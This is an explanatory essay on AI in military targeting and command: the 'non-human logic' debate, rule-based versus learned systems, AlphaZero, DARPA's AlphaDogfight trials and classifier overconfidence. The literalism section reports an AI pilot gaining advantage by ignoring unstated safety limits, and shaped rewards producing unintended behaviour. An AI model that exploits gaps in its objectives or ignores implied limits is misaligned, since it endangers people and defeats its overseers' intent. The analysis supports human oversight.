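# Non-human logic in weapons systems: machine reasoning and the case for human judgement in war

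## The warning and the systems it is about

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance footage, propose targets, steer drones and help staffs plan operations. Critics say that this brings a non-human logic into war. The phrase refers to the ways machines differ from people in how they reach military judgements. People use it to make several different claims, and they do not always mean the same machines. A ship's gun that fires on an incoming missile without a trigger pull, a program that marks vehicles in drone video and a chatbot that drafts options for a general have very little in common internally.

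Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher gave the warning about non-human logic in weapons its clearest early statement in *The Age of AI* (2021). The three, a former US secretary of state, a former chief executive of Google and a computer scientist, were worried about strategy. Commanders have always planned against human adversaries, whose conduct follows patterns that can be learned from experience. An AI that flies an aircraft or scans for targets "follows its own logic, which may be inscrutable to an adversary", they wrote in a passage reprinted in Gizmodo's *AI Could be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*. Feints and warning shots work because the opponent reads them roughly as a person would. Without that shared reading, rivals lose a way to bluff and, worse, a way to calm each other down. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher added that even the state fielding such a weapon may be unsure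 how powerful it is and what it will do next.

The warning draws on an example from board games. Newsweek's introduction to an excerpt from the book, *Machines Don't Blink*, cited AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and so developed "not-quite-human concepts" of the game.

Despite these concerns, the three did not conclude that armies should leave AI alone. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo Australia, they wrote that a halt to AI work by the United States and its allies would lead to "a less balanced world", with less regard for democratic accountability. According to Gardels in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, they wanted rival powers to agree on ways to allow more time for decisions in a crisis, and they wanted human beings to bear final responsibility for whether advanced weapons are used.

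The exact phrase "injection of non-human logic" has no traceable source in a primary document, but the idea predates the 2021 book. A chapter title in Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) calls deep neural networks, the software behind most modern AI, a "weird, alien world". *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, published in a Marine Corps University journal in 2023, looks some decades ahead to weapons able to "think about war in starkly dissimilar, likely nonhuman terms". Such predictions are striking because of the assumption that war has so far been entirely a human product. Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar with a background in psychology, described his interest in those terms to the Carnegie Council (2021), saying that conflict shaped human intelligence and that human intelligence shapes conflict in return.

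### Who gives the warning in 2026, and what each fears

Robin Geiss directs UNIDIR, the United Nations' research institute on disarmament. On 20 October 2026 he told journalists in New York that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in military affairs, according to Eurasia Review's *AI On Track To 'Crowd Out' Human Decision-Making In Warfare*. His account centres on speed. Armed forces compete to shorten the time between detecting a target and opening fire, which leaves people less time to think. UA.News' *UNIDIR director warns machine warfare is approaching* reports that Geiss also fears a loss of control over military processes as a whole, beyond any single weapon. He did not estimate how near that is. AI is entering early warning, reconnaissance and many other areas at once, and he found it "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control",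 as ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) quotes him. This uncertainty makes his warning harder to test, because he names no event that would confirm or refute it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of war, wants a narrower ban. Laurent Gisel, who heads its division on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told reporters in August that the ICRC did not want to ban every autonomous weapon. It wants to ban those whose effects the operator cannot adequately predict and those that directly target human beings (Al-Monitor, 2026). Its reason is that battlefields change quickly. After the launch, a soldier may surrender or fall wounded and so gain legal protection, civilians may walk into the area, or the weapon may meet a situation that no one anticipated. Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*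 quotes Gisel asking how anyone can limit an effect that nobody can predict. On 25 August the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, jointly described "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" as a moral red line (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). They had issued a first joint appeal in 2023 (UN Geneva, *Autonomous weapon controls*, 2026), and both appeals ask states for a treaty.

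*The falcon cannot hear the falconer* (Overton, 2026), written for the British campaign group Action on Armed Violence, links the danger to civilians with the growing difficulty of understanding the systems that armies use for targeting. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, describes how an intelligence assessment that an AI has partly made up could feed a targeting recommendation, which a person approves within seconds and a swarm of drones carries out. She names no strike in which this happened. Writers close to the armed forces have also taken up the theme. *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, in Dakota Digital Review, argues from experience of war games that people need more control within existing teams of humans and machines.

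*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US Defense Department study centre in Hawaii, calls much of the ethical anxiety about military AI "misplaced". It argues that long-range artillery, strategic bombing and precision missiles each put more distance between those who use force and those who suffer it, and that AI continues this trend. The argument is strong against anyone who treats remote killing as new, but weaker against Kissinger and his co-authors, because a howitzer does not choose its target. The paper also concedes a good deal to those who are worried, warning that the pressure to keep pace may put systems into the field before anyone fully understands their limits.

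### One strike, from detection to damage assessment

Which of these fears applies to an attack depends on the stage at which the software is used. US military doctrine divides an attack on a target that appears at short notice into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A truck-mounted rocket launcher at the edge of a wood could be such a target.

A drone films the area for hours, and software is first used to help someone notice the launcher in the footage. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to run trained software over drone video and mark objects of interest, because analysts had far more footage than they could watch. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls it the clearest available example of software improving accuracy in a supporting role. To fix the target, the staff establish what the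 object is and exactly where it is. Software can compare the marked object with radio intercepts, satellite images and earlier sightings, and score the match. If the launcher drives off, tracking software follows it from frame to frame and from one sensor to the next. When two trucks pass each other under trees, the software may end up following the wrong one.

Most of the judgement happens in the targeting step. The staff ask whether the launcher is a lawful military target, which weapon would destroy it, who else is nearby, whether the likely harm to civilians would be excessive, and whether other targets matter more. Software can rank the candidates, estimate the blast and suggest a munition. Israel's systems reportedly recommend munitions and strike schedules as well as targets (Arab News, *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*). A commander then approves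 or refuses the strike.

During the engagement, a crew releases the weapon, and its guidance software steers it to the approved point. An autonomous weapon would find and choose its own target at this stage, after launch. After the strike, a drone films the site again. Software can compare the images from before and after, and analysts judge whether the weapon destroyed the launcher and whether it hurt anyone else. Their answer goes back into the database where the next search begins.

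The commander's approval comes fourth in a sequence of six steps, and by then software may have found the object, matched it and ranked it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran in 2026, said that AI tools had cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. He also promised, according to Arab News, that humans would always make the "final decisions on what to shoot". Both statements can be true, but the person making the final decision may see only what the earlier steps have put on the screen, and so might not recognise an error of the kind Hehir describes.

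Software can work only on what sensors and databases record, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that digitised targeting therefore leaves out whatever nobody has measured. It cites David Omand, a former head of British signals intelligence, who feared that institutions would get better at counting examples of behaviour than at explaining them. In the case of the launcher, the data may show that the same van visited twelve times, but not why the driver came.

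### Weapons, targeting aids and command advice

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) repeats a common classification of such machines by the human's role. A human "in the loop" must order each attack, a human "on the loop" watches and can override, and a human "out of the loop" has no part in the attack once it has begun. A Harpy-class loitering munition circles over an area until it detects a target, and can then dive on it without a human order.

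A decision-support system, such as Maven, proposes targets, assessments or courses of action for people to approve. ARI calls Maven "a non-lethal application with lethal implications". The software does not fire weapons itself, but it influences what others fire at.

Command advice is also decision support, but it serves a different part of command and control (the people, procedures and networks through which commanders direct forces). A targeting aid helps identify and locate objects such as launchers. Command advice helps commanders decide what to do, such as whether a brigade should cross a river tonight, or whether to treat an enemy's radio silence as a sign of an attack or a broken transmitter. Misidentifying an object can kill the people beside it. Misjudging an enemy's intentions can start a battle that neither side planned, and the mistake is harder to catch because a photograph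 can't establish what an enemy intends.

These systems differ in the last thing a person has to do, which is what matters for human control. The person switches on an autonomous weapon, approves a targeting aid's proposal, or writes an order after reading command advice. One operation may combine these systems, as when a staff uses a targeting aid to choose an area and then releases an autonomous drone over it.

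### Written rules, trained classifiers and language models

A system's military role does not show how its software works. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that policymakers and researchers keep conflating conventional autonomous weapons with those that run on modern AI, and that existing treaties do not distinguish between them either. The distinction matters for the charge of non-human logic because some of the most autonomous weapons in service use no machine learning.

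A plain example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects a ship against missiles in the last seconds of their flight, when events move too fast for a sailor to aim the gun. Its software is a rule-based system, which follows instructions that people wrote. Put simply, it fires if an object is closing on the ship, within a set range, above a set speed and on a course that will hit. Aegis, the US Navy's larger combat system, applies instructions of this kind to many aircraft and missiles at once and over much greater distances. ARI quotes a journalist's description of the code in Aegis and in the Army's Patriot missile defences as "straightforward, deterministic IF-THEN codes". The logic comes from human engineers, and the machine applies it faster than a person could. The same input yields the same output, and engineers can trace why. The rules may be bad, and such systems have caused fatal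 accidents, but an investigator can find the instruction that led to the shot.

A learned model has no such list, and nobody writes down what a launcher looks like. To build an image classifier of the sort Maven uses, developers collect thousands of pictures in which people have labelled the objects, including launchers. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels. In use, the model turns a new image into a label and a score, such as "launcher, 0.91". The score reflects how strongly the image resembles the training data, and it can be high when the label is wrong. The designers can inspect every number inside the model and still be unable to explain its answer. The talk of another logic has some basis here, since the model identifies launchers by a criterion that no person chose and perhaps no person could state.

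Language models are also learned models, trained on text to produce text. The Atlantic Council gives an example of how a military staff might use one. A Chinese commander whose outlook was shaped partly by the 1979 war with Vietnam may be cautious in mountains. Most military models have no way to include such a detail, but a language model trained on Chinese memoirs, doctrine and military history could take it into account. The example illustrates a hope for the technology and leaves open whether the answer would be right. An analyst can check a classifier's label against the picture but has no similar way to check a paragraph about a stranger's caution, which the model will write just as fluently when it has no evidence. The word "non-human" also fits language models awkwardly because they learn from what people wrote, though they produce advice by predicting text and not from experience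 of command.

### What armies use at the end of 2026

All of these kinds of software are in military service. The Hoover Institution lists the Navy's close-in guns and smart anti-ship mines among the automatic systems of earlier decades that are still around. Trained classifiers and other learned models support targeting in the US and Israeli armed forces, and the most closely reported cases are Gaza and Iran. Language models arrived more recently. According to the news reports that ARI collects, US forces used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through the Maven system in the war with Iran, and had also used it in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Geiss also lists uses in cyberattacks, information operations and the nuclear field, and says that armed groups already plan operations with AI.

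It is usually unknown how much any of this software contributes to a particular attack. Cooper did not name any systems when he praised his AI tools. According to Hehir, the US Department of War was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024 and replied that it could not determine whether AI had played a part. If that answer is accurate, the information is missing from the military's own records as well as from what it tells the public.

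Opinions differ most over autonomous weapons. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) holds that weapons completely beyond human control are largely "a conceptual possibility rather than an actual military reality". ARI says autonomy in lethal systems has existed for half a century. The two claims cover different weapons. ARI counts any weapon that can select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot, including Phalanx, even with a crew standing by to switch it off. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* doubts only the existence of weapons that nobody can stop.

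A Russian attack in July 2026 has since left less room for that doubt. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) draws on New York Times reporting to describe a group of drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia on 6 July with no link to their operators. Their developers had trained the guidance software to find fuel canisters, and the intended targets were near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded beside people running for shelter, killing three of them. Moffett calls it the first reported case of lethal autonomous weapons used against civilians, a claim that depends on wartime reporting and on how such weapons are defined. Because the drones were trained to find objects, they fit the ICRC's category of unpredictable weapons better than its category of weapons that target people.

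## What "non-human logic" can mean

The phrase "non-human logic" covers at least five claims about machines. A system can fit one of them without fitting the others.

- Association: the machine reaches its answer through statistical patterns that it learned in training, and no step in the process is a consideration that a person could offer as a reason.
- Opacity: neither users nor developers can say why the machine gave a particular output.
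- Literalism: the machine pursues the objective that people gave it and ignores limits that they assumed but did not state.
- No stake: the machine has no body and no fear, and loses nothing whatever the outcome.
- Illegibility: an adversary cannot infer the machine's intentions from its behaviour, or change its behaviour with threats, warnings and concessions.

### A gun, a chess program and a simulated pilot

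Three very different machines can serve as test cases. The first is Phalanx, the rule-based gun that defends ships against missiles.

AlphaZero has no written instructions for playing well. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess and had it play against itself, starting with random moves. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move, p, and a forecast of the result, v. A search then plays out many continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet tried often. The search produces its own set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the result z is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, θ, to reduce this quantity:

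l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term grows as the forecast gets further from the result, the second grows as the network's move probabilities get further from those of the search, and the third penalises large values of θ. The calculation uses no human games. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was outperforming Stockfish, a champion chess program, and the fully trained version lost none of their 100 games.

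The third machine, an AI pilot built by Heron Systems, flew a simulated F-16. In August 2020 it beat AI pilots from seven other companies to win the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. It then beat an experienced human pilot with the call sign "Banger" 5–0 in the simulator. DARPA's programme manager said it had done so "in this limited environment", according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

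Heron's program did its most extreme flying against other AI pilots, before it faced Banger. It turned straight at its opponent, fired and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, as the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' own account, describes the fights against Banger as "quick kills at the merge", the point where the two aircraft meet. Banger survived the early passes and drew out the fight only in the fifth round, and he never fired a shot. The machine had an important advantage in its perfect information about the state of the fight, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic.

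| Claim | Ship defence gun | AlphaZero | Heron's AI pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | No | In part | Mostly |
| Opacity | Low | High, though researchers have reduced it | High for any single manoeuvre |
| Literalism | Yes | Yes, but harmless | Yes |
| No stake | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Illegibility | Easy to predict, impossible to deter | Hard to predict, nothing to deter | Partly predictable with practice, impossible to deter |

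### Association and reasons

The gun does not work by association at all, since its engineers had reasons for each rule.

AlphaZero only partly fits the claim. Its network stores associations between positions and results, but its search also examines what would follow from each move. An analyst can read the expected line of play and find something close to an ordinary reason, such as that one move keeps an advantage and another loses it. The search is also selective, examining about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues called this selective search "arguably" the more human-like approach.

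Heron's pilot is closer to pure association. It learned by trial and error over thousands of simulated fights. DeMay and colleagues, who built practice opponents for the competitors, explain that this kind of training produces a policy, a mapping from each situation to an action. The policy reflects which actions earned rewards and need not contain reasons such as "turn left because the opponent is low on speed".

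People do not always act on stated reasons either. Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, admired the commander of genius who decides well amid chaos and poor information. Kenneth Payne told the Carnegie Council that such a commander knows what to do "almost unconsciously". A fighter pilot's trained reflexes are similar. But unlike a policy that maps situations to actions, a commander can answer questions about a decision afterwards. Jon Lindsay points out in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that senior officers press subordinates to justify their decisions and that courts martial may investigate the controversial ones.

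Language models learn from human writing, so they may reproduce human strategy, including its bad habits. They will also justify their advice on request, though the justification may not describe the computation that produced it. Even a machine that learns nothing from people can reach the same answers they do. AlphaZero independently discovered each of the twelve most popular human chess openings and played them often in training. The claim about association accurately describes how many learned models work, but it is a poor guide to whether their advice will look strange.

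### Opacity

Written rules can be hard to understand. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. He argued, in a paper that Lindsay revisits, that the human mind cannot fully comprehend the many conditions that arise when the parts of such a large program interact. He added that fire-control software depends on assumptions about the enemy's weapons, which the enemy may change on the day of battle. So even if people can trace a shot afterwards, they may not have been able to foresee it. Phalanx is far smaller than the system Parnas feared, so his objection applies to it only weakly.

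Learned models are harder to explain, but researchers have made some progress with AlphaZero. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) showed that many human chess concepts can be reliably reconstructed from the network's internal representation of the board. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the network for concepts that people did not already have. They represented each concept as a pattern in the network's internal activity, using as few elements as possible. They kept only patterns that could help another AI program play and that contained information missing from human games. They then used these patterns to make chess puzzles for four top grandmasters.

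The grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying examples. In one position, most players would capture with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero may encode knowledge beyond what humans already have, but that this knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". Strangeness is an advantage here because the machine found good ideas that players had missed for centuries, and people could learn them.

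This is encouraging evidence that machine reasoning need not stay opaque, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers had full access to the network and no deadline, their pupils were among the best players in the world, and chess has a clear standard for a good move. An officer who has seconds to approve a target has none of these advantages. The method also assumes that each concept has a simple linear form inside the network, so it may miss concepts that do not.

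After the fights with Heron's pilot, Banger offered a sensible explanation that the machine had won because it did not share an air force pilot's trained habits. That explains the general pattern of its flying but not why it turned at a particular instant. When an attack goes wrong, investigators need to explain the particular output. Opacity therefore remains a serious objection to the military use of learned models, although it depends on the time and access people have to investigate them, and both may improve.

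### Literal objectives

Literalism doesn't depend on machine learning, and Phalanx may be the clearest example. It treats a friendly aircraft that meets its criteria for an incoming missile as a target unless engineers have written an exception, whereas a sailor would not need to be told to make one.

AlphaZero is just as literal, but this does no harm because the score of a chess game captures everything the players want to achieve. No one has such a score for a battle, where a commander who orders a bridge destroyed also wants the hospital beside it left standing, the ammunition to last until Friday and the neighbouring brigade still able to retreat.

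In the AlphaDogfight Trials, the unstated limits came from pilot training. Air force instructions tell pilots not to pass within 500 feet of each other in practice fights and restrict the angles from which they may fire. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* explains that the AI gained an advantage because it did not have to follow these instructions. The AI stayed within the forces that a real F-16 can withstand, but it flew in ways that its human opponent had spent years learning to avoid.

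Whether this was a fault depends on what the 500-foot rule is for. One purpose is to prevent accidents in training, and a pilot who follows it in a real fight may lose to an opponent who does not. In that respect, the machine exposed a bad habit. But according to the Center for Public Integrity, the rule also protects pilots in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and wreck his own engine. If so, some of Heron's simulated victories might have destroyed both aircraft in real combat.

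Developers often give a learning program extra rewards during a fight for conduct that experts consider good, because the program learns slowly from a single score at the end. DeMay and colleagues warn that these extra rewards tend to encourage behaviour that is unintended or "not in the spirit of the game". Their team preferred to start its programs on easy tasks and gradually make the tasks harder.

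The later flight tests suggest that people can impose a limit once they have thought of it. DARPA's programme went on to put AI in control of the X-62A, an experimental jet derived from the F-16 and described in Smithsonian magazine's *Does a Fighter Pilot Have to Be Human?* (2024). By September 2023 it was flying against a human-piloted F-16, though the team did not disclose who won. The two jets came as close as 2,000 feet, nose to nose, and the safety pilots on board never had to take over, according to Freethink's *Watch the first AI vs. human dogfight using military jets*. Somebody had decided on the larger distance in advance, whether it came from the software or from the test plan.

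War makes this harder because the limits change. Payne notes that a commander may load rules of engagement into a machine, send it off and then change his mind as the situation develops. A human subordinate who sees white flags can guess that the order no longer applies. Literalism is the strongest of the five claims because it applies to both hand-written and learned systems and can't be fixed by making the machine better at its stated task.

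### No body and no stake

A program cannot feel fear, but neither can a gun, a torpedo or a landmine. The absence of fear therefore matters only if it changes what the machine does.

The Center for Public Integrity links Heron's head-on attacks to the lack of a self-preservation instinct. That is plausible for a comparison with a pilot in a real aircraft, but the trials cannot establish it, because Banger was using a virtual-reality headset and a joystick and was in no danger either. He said his habits held him back, and habits can persist without the danger that created them. The AI pilot also had an incentive of sorts to survive, since being shot down meant losing the fight. It scored 213 kills against other AI pilots and died 16 times. Designers who want a more cautious machine can increase the penalty for losing during training, and the machine does not have to feel anything for this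 to work.

Machines can be useful because they have nothing at stake. Peter Singer, who studies robotic warfare, told the Center for Public Integrity that uncrewed aircraft could take enemy fire that would otherwise hit pilots. Machines also don't lose their composure. Payne recalls that an unexpected move by the program AlphaGo shook the Go champion Lee Sedol so much that he went up to the roof for a cigarette, and then lost the game.

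The remaining claim is true but has limited consequences for tactics, since designers can build systems that imitate caution. Whether fear and mercy have moral value of their own is a separate question that dogfight results can't answer.

### Reading and deterring a machine

An adversary may be able to predict a machine but not deter it. Anyone who learned the thresholds in the Phalanx gun could predict its behaviour better than any sailor's. No threat would make the gun hold its fire, though one might persuade the ship's captain to switch it off.

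AlphaZero's plans surprise strong chess players, but chess is a poor guide to a crisis between states. Chess leaves no room for compromise because one side's win is the other's loss, whereas both sides in a crisis may want to avoid a war.

The dogfights are more informative. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Banger tried to learn the program's methods and lasted longer in each round. This suggests he could partly read its behaviour after a few minutes of practice. Deterring it would have been harder, because a pilot who refuses to turn away in a head-on pass relies on the other pilot's fear of a collision, and the program had no such fear.

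Payne described a RAND war game that shows how non-human logic could affect relations between states. Human players acted out a confrontation between China and the United States with its allies. They had to assume that both sides had autonomous systems advising or deciding at the highest level. Each side suspected that the other had left more to its machines and would escalate sooner, so each had an incentive to move first. As far as Payne knew, no computer took part, and the escalation came from what the players believed about machines. Payne was unsure whether a real crisis would go the same way.

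Lindsay argues that war is partly a contest over who will bear more pain, and that a government shows how much it cares about the outcome by putting soldiers at risk. A state that sends robots instead doesn't show this, and may even appear afraid of casualties. Its opponent might then test its resolve by attacking civilians or prolonging the war. This is a serious argument about deterrence, but it doesn't depend on non-human reasoning, since it applies equally to drones under remote control.

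Kissinger and his co-authors were right that machines can disrupt the signals on which rivals depend. The danger is greatest when a machine acts before anyone can respond to those signals. As long as people decide whether to fight on, an adversary can still threaten or reassure them.

### Payne and Johnson on command

In *I, Warbot* (2021), Payne argues that machines will be excellent fighters and poor strategists. He told the Carnegie Council that he considers the arrival of non-human decisions about killing revolutionary. He places these decisions first at the tactical level, where the task resembles a game in which each side responds to the other's moves, and speed and accuracy matter a great deal. Strategy requires judging what the enemy intends, how hard he will fight and even what one's own side wants. Payne thinks such judgements take imagination and empathy, in the sense of working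 out what is going on in someone else's head.

Payne's favourite example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. General Curtis LeMay wanted to invade Cuba, and President Kennedy asked him how the Soviet leader would respond. LeMay predicted no response. Payne takes Kennedy's question to be the essence of strategy. The story also weakens any sharp contrast between people and machines, since LeMay answered the question badly despite his long military career. Payne calls human mind-reading "pretty patchy".

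Payne's explanation of why machines win games has not held up as well. He attributed AlphaGo's success to brute computing force and looking further ahead. That describes Stockfish better than AlphaZero, which used a similar design to AlphaGo's successor and beat Stockfish while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions. His point about scope still holds. AlphaZero's method can learn several games, but *Learning to Play* notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Payne also qualified his verdict on strategy with "for now, at least". Language models can now write at length about an opponent's motives, which makes the question more open, and in 2026 he tested some of them in simulated crises.

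James Johnson's *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) raises a similar doubt about command. The OODA loop, devised by the American strategist John Boyd, describes a decision as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Johnson argues that Boyd cared most about orientation, the step in which a person makes sense of what he observes. Orientation draws on culture, experience and inherited instincts as well as new information. Military writers often take the loop's lesson to be that the faster side wins, and the AlphaDogfight result seems to support them, because the AI could adjust its flying far faster than Banger could. But learned models extend patterns from past data, and Johnson argues that war keeps producing situations with no close precedent. He accepts that such models can speed up standardised work like satellite navigation and logistics.

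Payne wants a "firebreak" between the machines that direct the fighting and the people who decide strategy, though he admits that nobody knows quite where it should be. Johnson thinks that confining AI to tactics will do little to contain its strategic effects, because small military actions can have large political results. He concludes that human judgement becomes more important at every level as automation spreads. Johnson's argument is more convincing, because a single mistaken attack can widen a war. His stronger claim, that machines cannot reliably help commanders understand a strategic situation, is theoretical. Confirming it would require comparing how people and machines perform in the same unfamiliar situations, including those in which people do badly.

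### Machines inside institutions

Lindsay and Anthony King object that focusing on how machines reason neglects the organisation around them. Lindsay divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, and argues that current AI automates prediction. A forecasting program can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet. Commercial AI succeeds where institutions have already produced plentiful data and agreement on goals. War tends to destroy both, because enemies deceive each other, conditions change, and allies and ministries quarrel over goals. Lindsay therefore expects automation to work best in the most bureaucratic parts of an army, such as logistics and personnel, and to make armies more dependent on people who can supply data and repair systems.

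King reaches a related conclusion in *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), arguing from 123 interviews that AI serves human organisations and does not replace them. Interviews are good evidence of how people in those organisations understand their work, but weaker evidence of how much a ranked list on a screen has shaped a choice that an officer regards as his own.

Some of Lindsay's scepticism has dated. He joked that war at machine speed would always be ten years away, which fits poorly with Admiral Cooper's account of the 2026 campaign against Iran. But faster processing doesn't refute his main argument, because the tools still depend on people to decide what counts as a target and how much error to accept. Such institutional choices account for much of what looks like machine logic. Heron's pilot flew as it did partly because people had built a contest that rewarded kills and left out the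 air force's training rules.

This objection is strongest against literalism, which it blames on the people who set the objective rather than on a peculiarity of machines. It also answers the crude version of illegibility, since an adversary can study the organisation that deploys a weapon. It is much weaker against opacity, because an army may be able to explain why it chose a threshold of 0.9 for its target-recognition software and still have no idea why the software gave a particular van a score of 0.91.

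## Machine errors under battlefield conditions

A target-recognition model learns from one collection of images and is then used on others. Its error rate in testing is a good guide to its error rate in use when the two sets of images are similar, but may be of little use to a commander when they differ. Brittleness is a sharp fall in performance when conditions change, even slightly. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* points out that models can fail because of variations that a person would expect to be irrelevant. Tuning can make a model more brittle. If developers train a model on many landscapes but keep adjusting it until it does well at a test site in temperate Europe, it may do badly in the tropics even though its training data included tropical scenes.

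A model's error rate is an average over a particular mix of conditions, so it's hard to use without knowing the mix. Suppose a model correctly identifies 95% of launchers in clear pictures and 30% of launchers under netting. If nine in ten test pictures are clear, it scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 30 = 88.5% in testing. An enemy who expects drones will cover most of his launchers, so the mix in the field may be the reverse. The same model, with no fault in its software, would then score 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 30 = 36.5%.

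The Pentagon's Project Maven has had this problem at least twice. When its first models went abroad in 2017, Jack Shanahan, the general in charge, said that the software still worked but was flying over land with more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals it hadn't seen in training. His team needed the first five days of a deployment to refine it, according to remarks reposted by Deep Blue Horizon (2017). The problem recurred when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, which ARI attributes to training data from the Middle East and Afghanistan. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, said that the software "wasn't adapted to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks". US staff gathered more satellite images, had the models retrained overnight and began to find the Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The models failed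 on unfamiliar ground, but people who noticed the failure could repair it, with the advantage that their own army was not under attack.

Few accuracy figures for Maven are public. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are old for this technology, and they don't include analysts' accuracy in bad weather, which is presumably lower too.

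### Wrong and confident

A low accuracy rate would do less harm if the software gave a warning when it was likely to be wrong. Classifiers often don't, and the reason lies in how they usually calculate confidence. The model first gives each possible label a raw score, z. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, using this formula for each label k:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a model has three labels, launcher, lorry and building, and gives a picture raw scores of 4, 1.5 and 0.5. The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 4.5 and 1.6, so the launcher's share of the total is 54.6 / 60.7, or 0.90. The model has no label for a farm trailer carrying a long pipe, but a long cylinder on wheels may produce much the same raw scores as a launcher. Because the shares must still add up to 1, the model would then label the trailer a launcher with about 0.90 confidence. That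 figure compares the launcher label with the other two, and does not measure how different the picture is from the training data. Developers can add a label for "something else" or a separate check for unfamiliar images, and both help, but neither can cover everything that turns up in a war.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the labels it assigns with 0.9 confidence are correct. Developers measure calibration, like accuracy, on one mix of conditions, and it may not hold on another.

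The best-known military example is an experimental US Air Force program that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence official, described in 2021. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had done well with data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time but confident that it was right 90% of the time. If those figures are averages, an officer looking at 100 of its labels would have expected ten mistakes and got 75. Raising the confidence threshold would have helped little, because the wrong answers also had high scores.

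This case is well known, but the evidence for it is thin. It consists of one general's remarks, with no published test report and no count of the images. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody outside the programme can say which of them mattered. Air Force Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Defense One described a change of data and no field trial. The direction of the result is still believable, since one would expect it from the arithmetic above.

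Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and wanted the Air Force to continue the work. He is probably right about the cause, but the problem is hard to fix. A carmaker can photograph more pedestrians when it needs to, but nobody can photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle on request. Developers therefore generate artificial images from the real ones they have, which adds angles and lighting but can't add a feature of the missile that no one has seen.

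### Camouflage, decoys and jamming

An enemy can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose, and most of the methods are older than AI. Camouflage hides the features that raise the launcher's raw score, so the software misses the launcher. A decoy supplies those features without a launcher, so the software reports one that isn't there. Smoke hides part of the image, and the model, working from whatever outlines remain, may make either error.

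Jamming cuts the radio link to the operator or corrupts the satellite signals a drone uses to find its position, but it leaves the image untouched. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian company that spent a long time tuning a drone for Ukraine and found it obsolete within three months because jamming had changed. Anduril, an American arms company, had trouble in Ukraine with its Ghost reconnaissance drone. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and jamming could disrupt its flight plans. Anduril replied that everyone had had problems with jamming and that a later model applied the lessons. Better image recognition would not have prevented these navigation failures. But jamming does affect recognition indirectly, because armies respond by moving more decisions on board the drone, which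 removes the operator who might have noticed a mistaken label.

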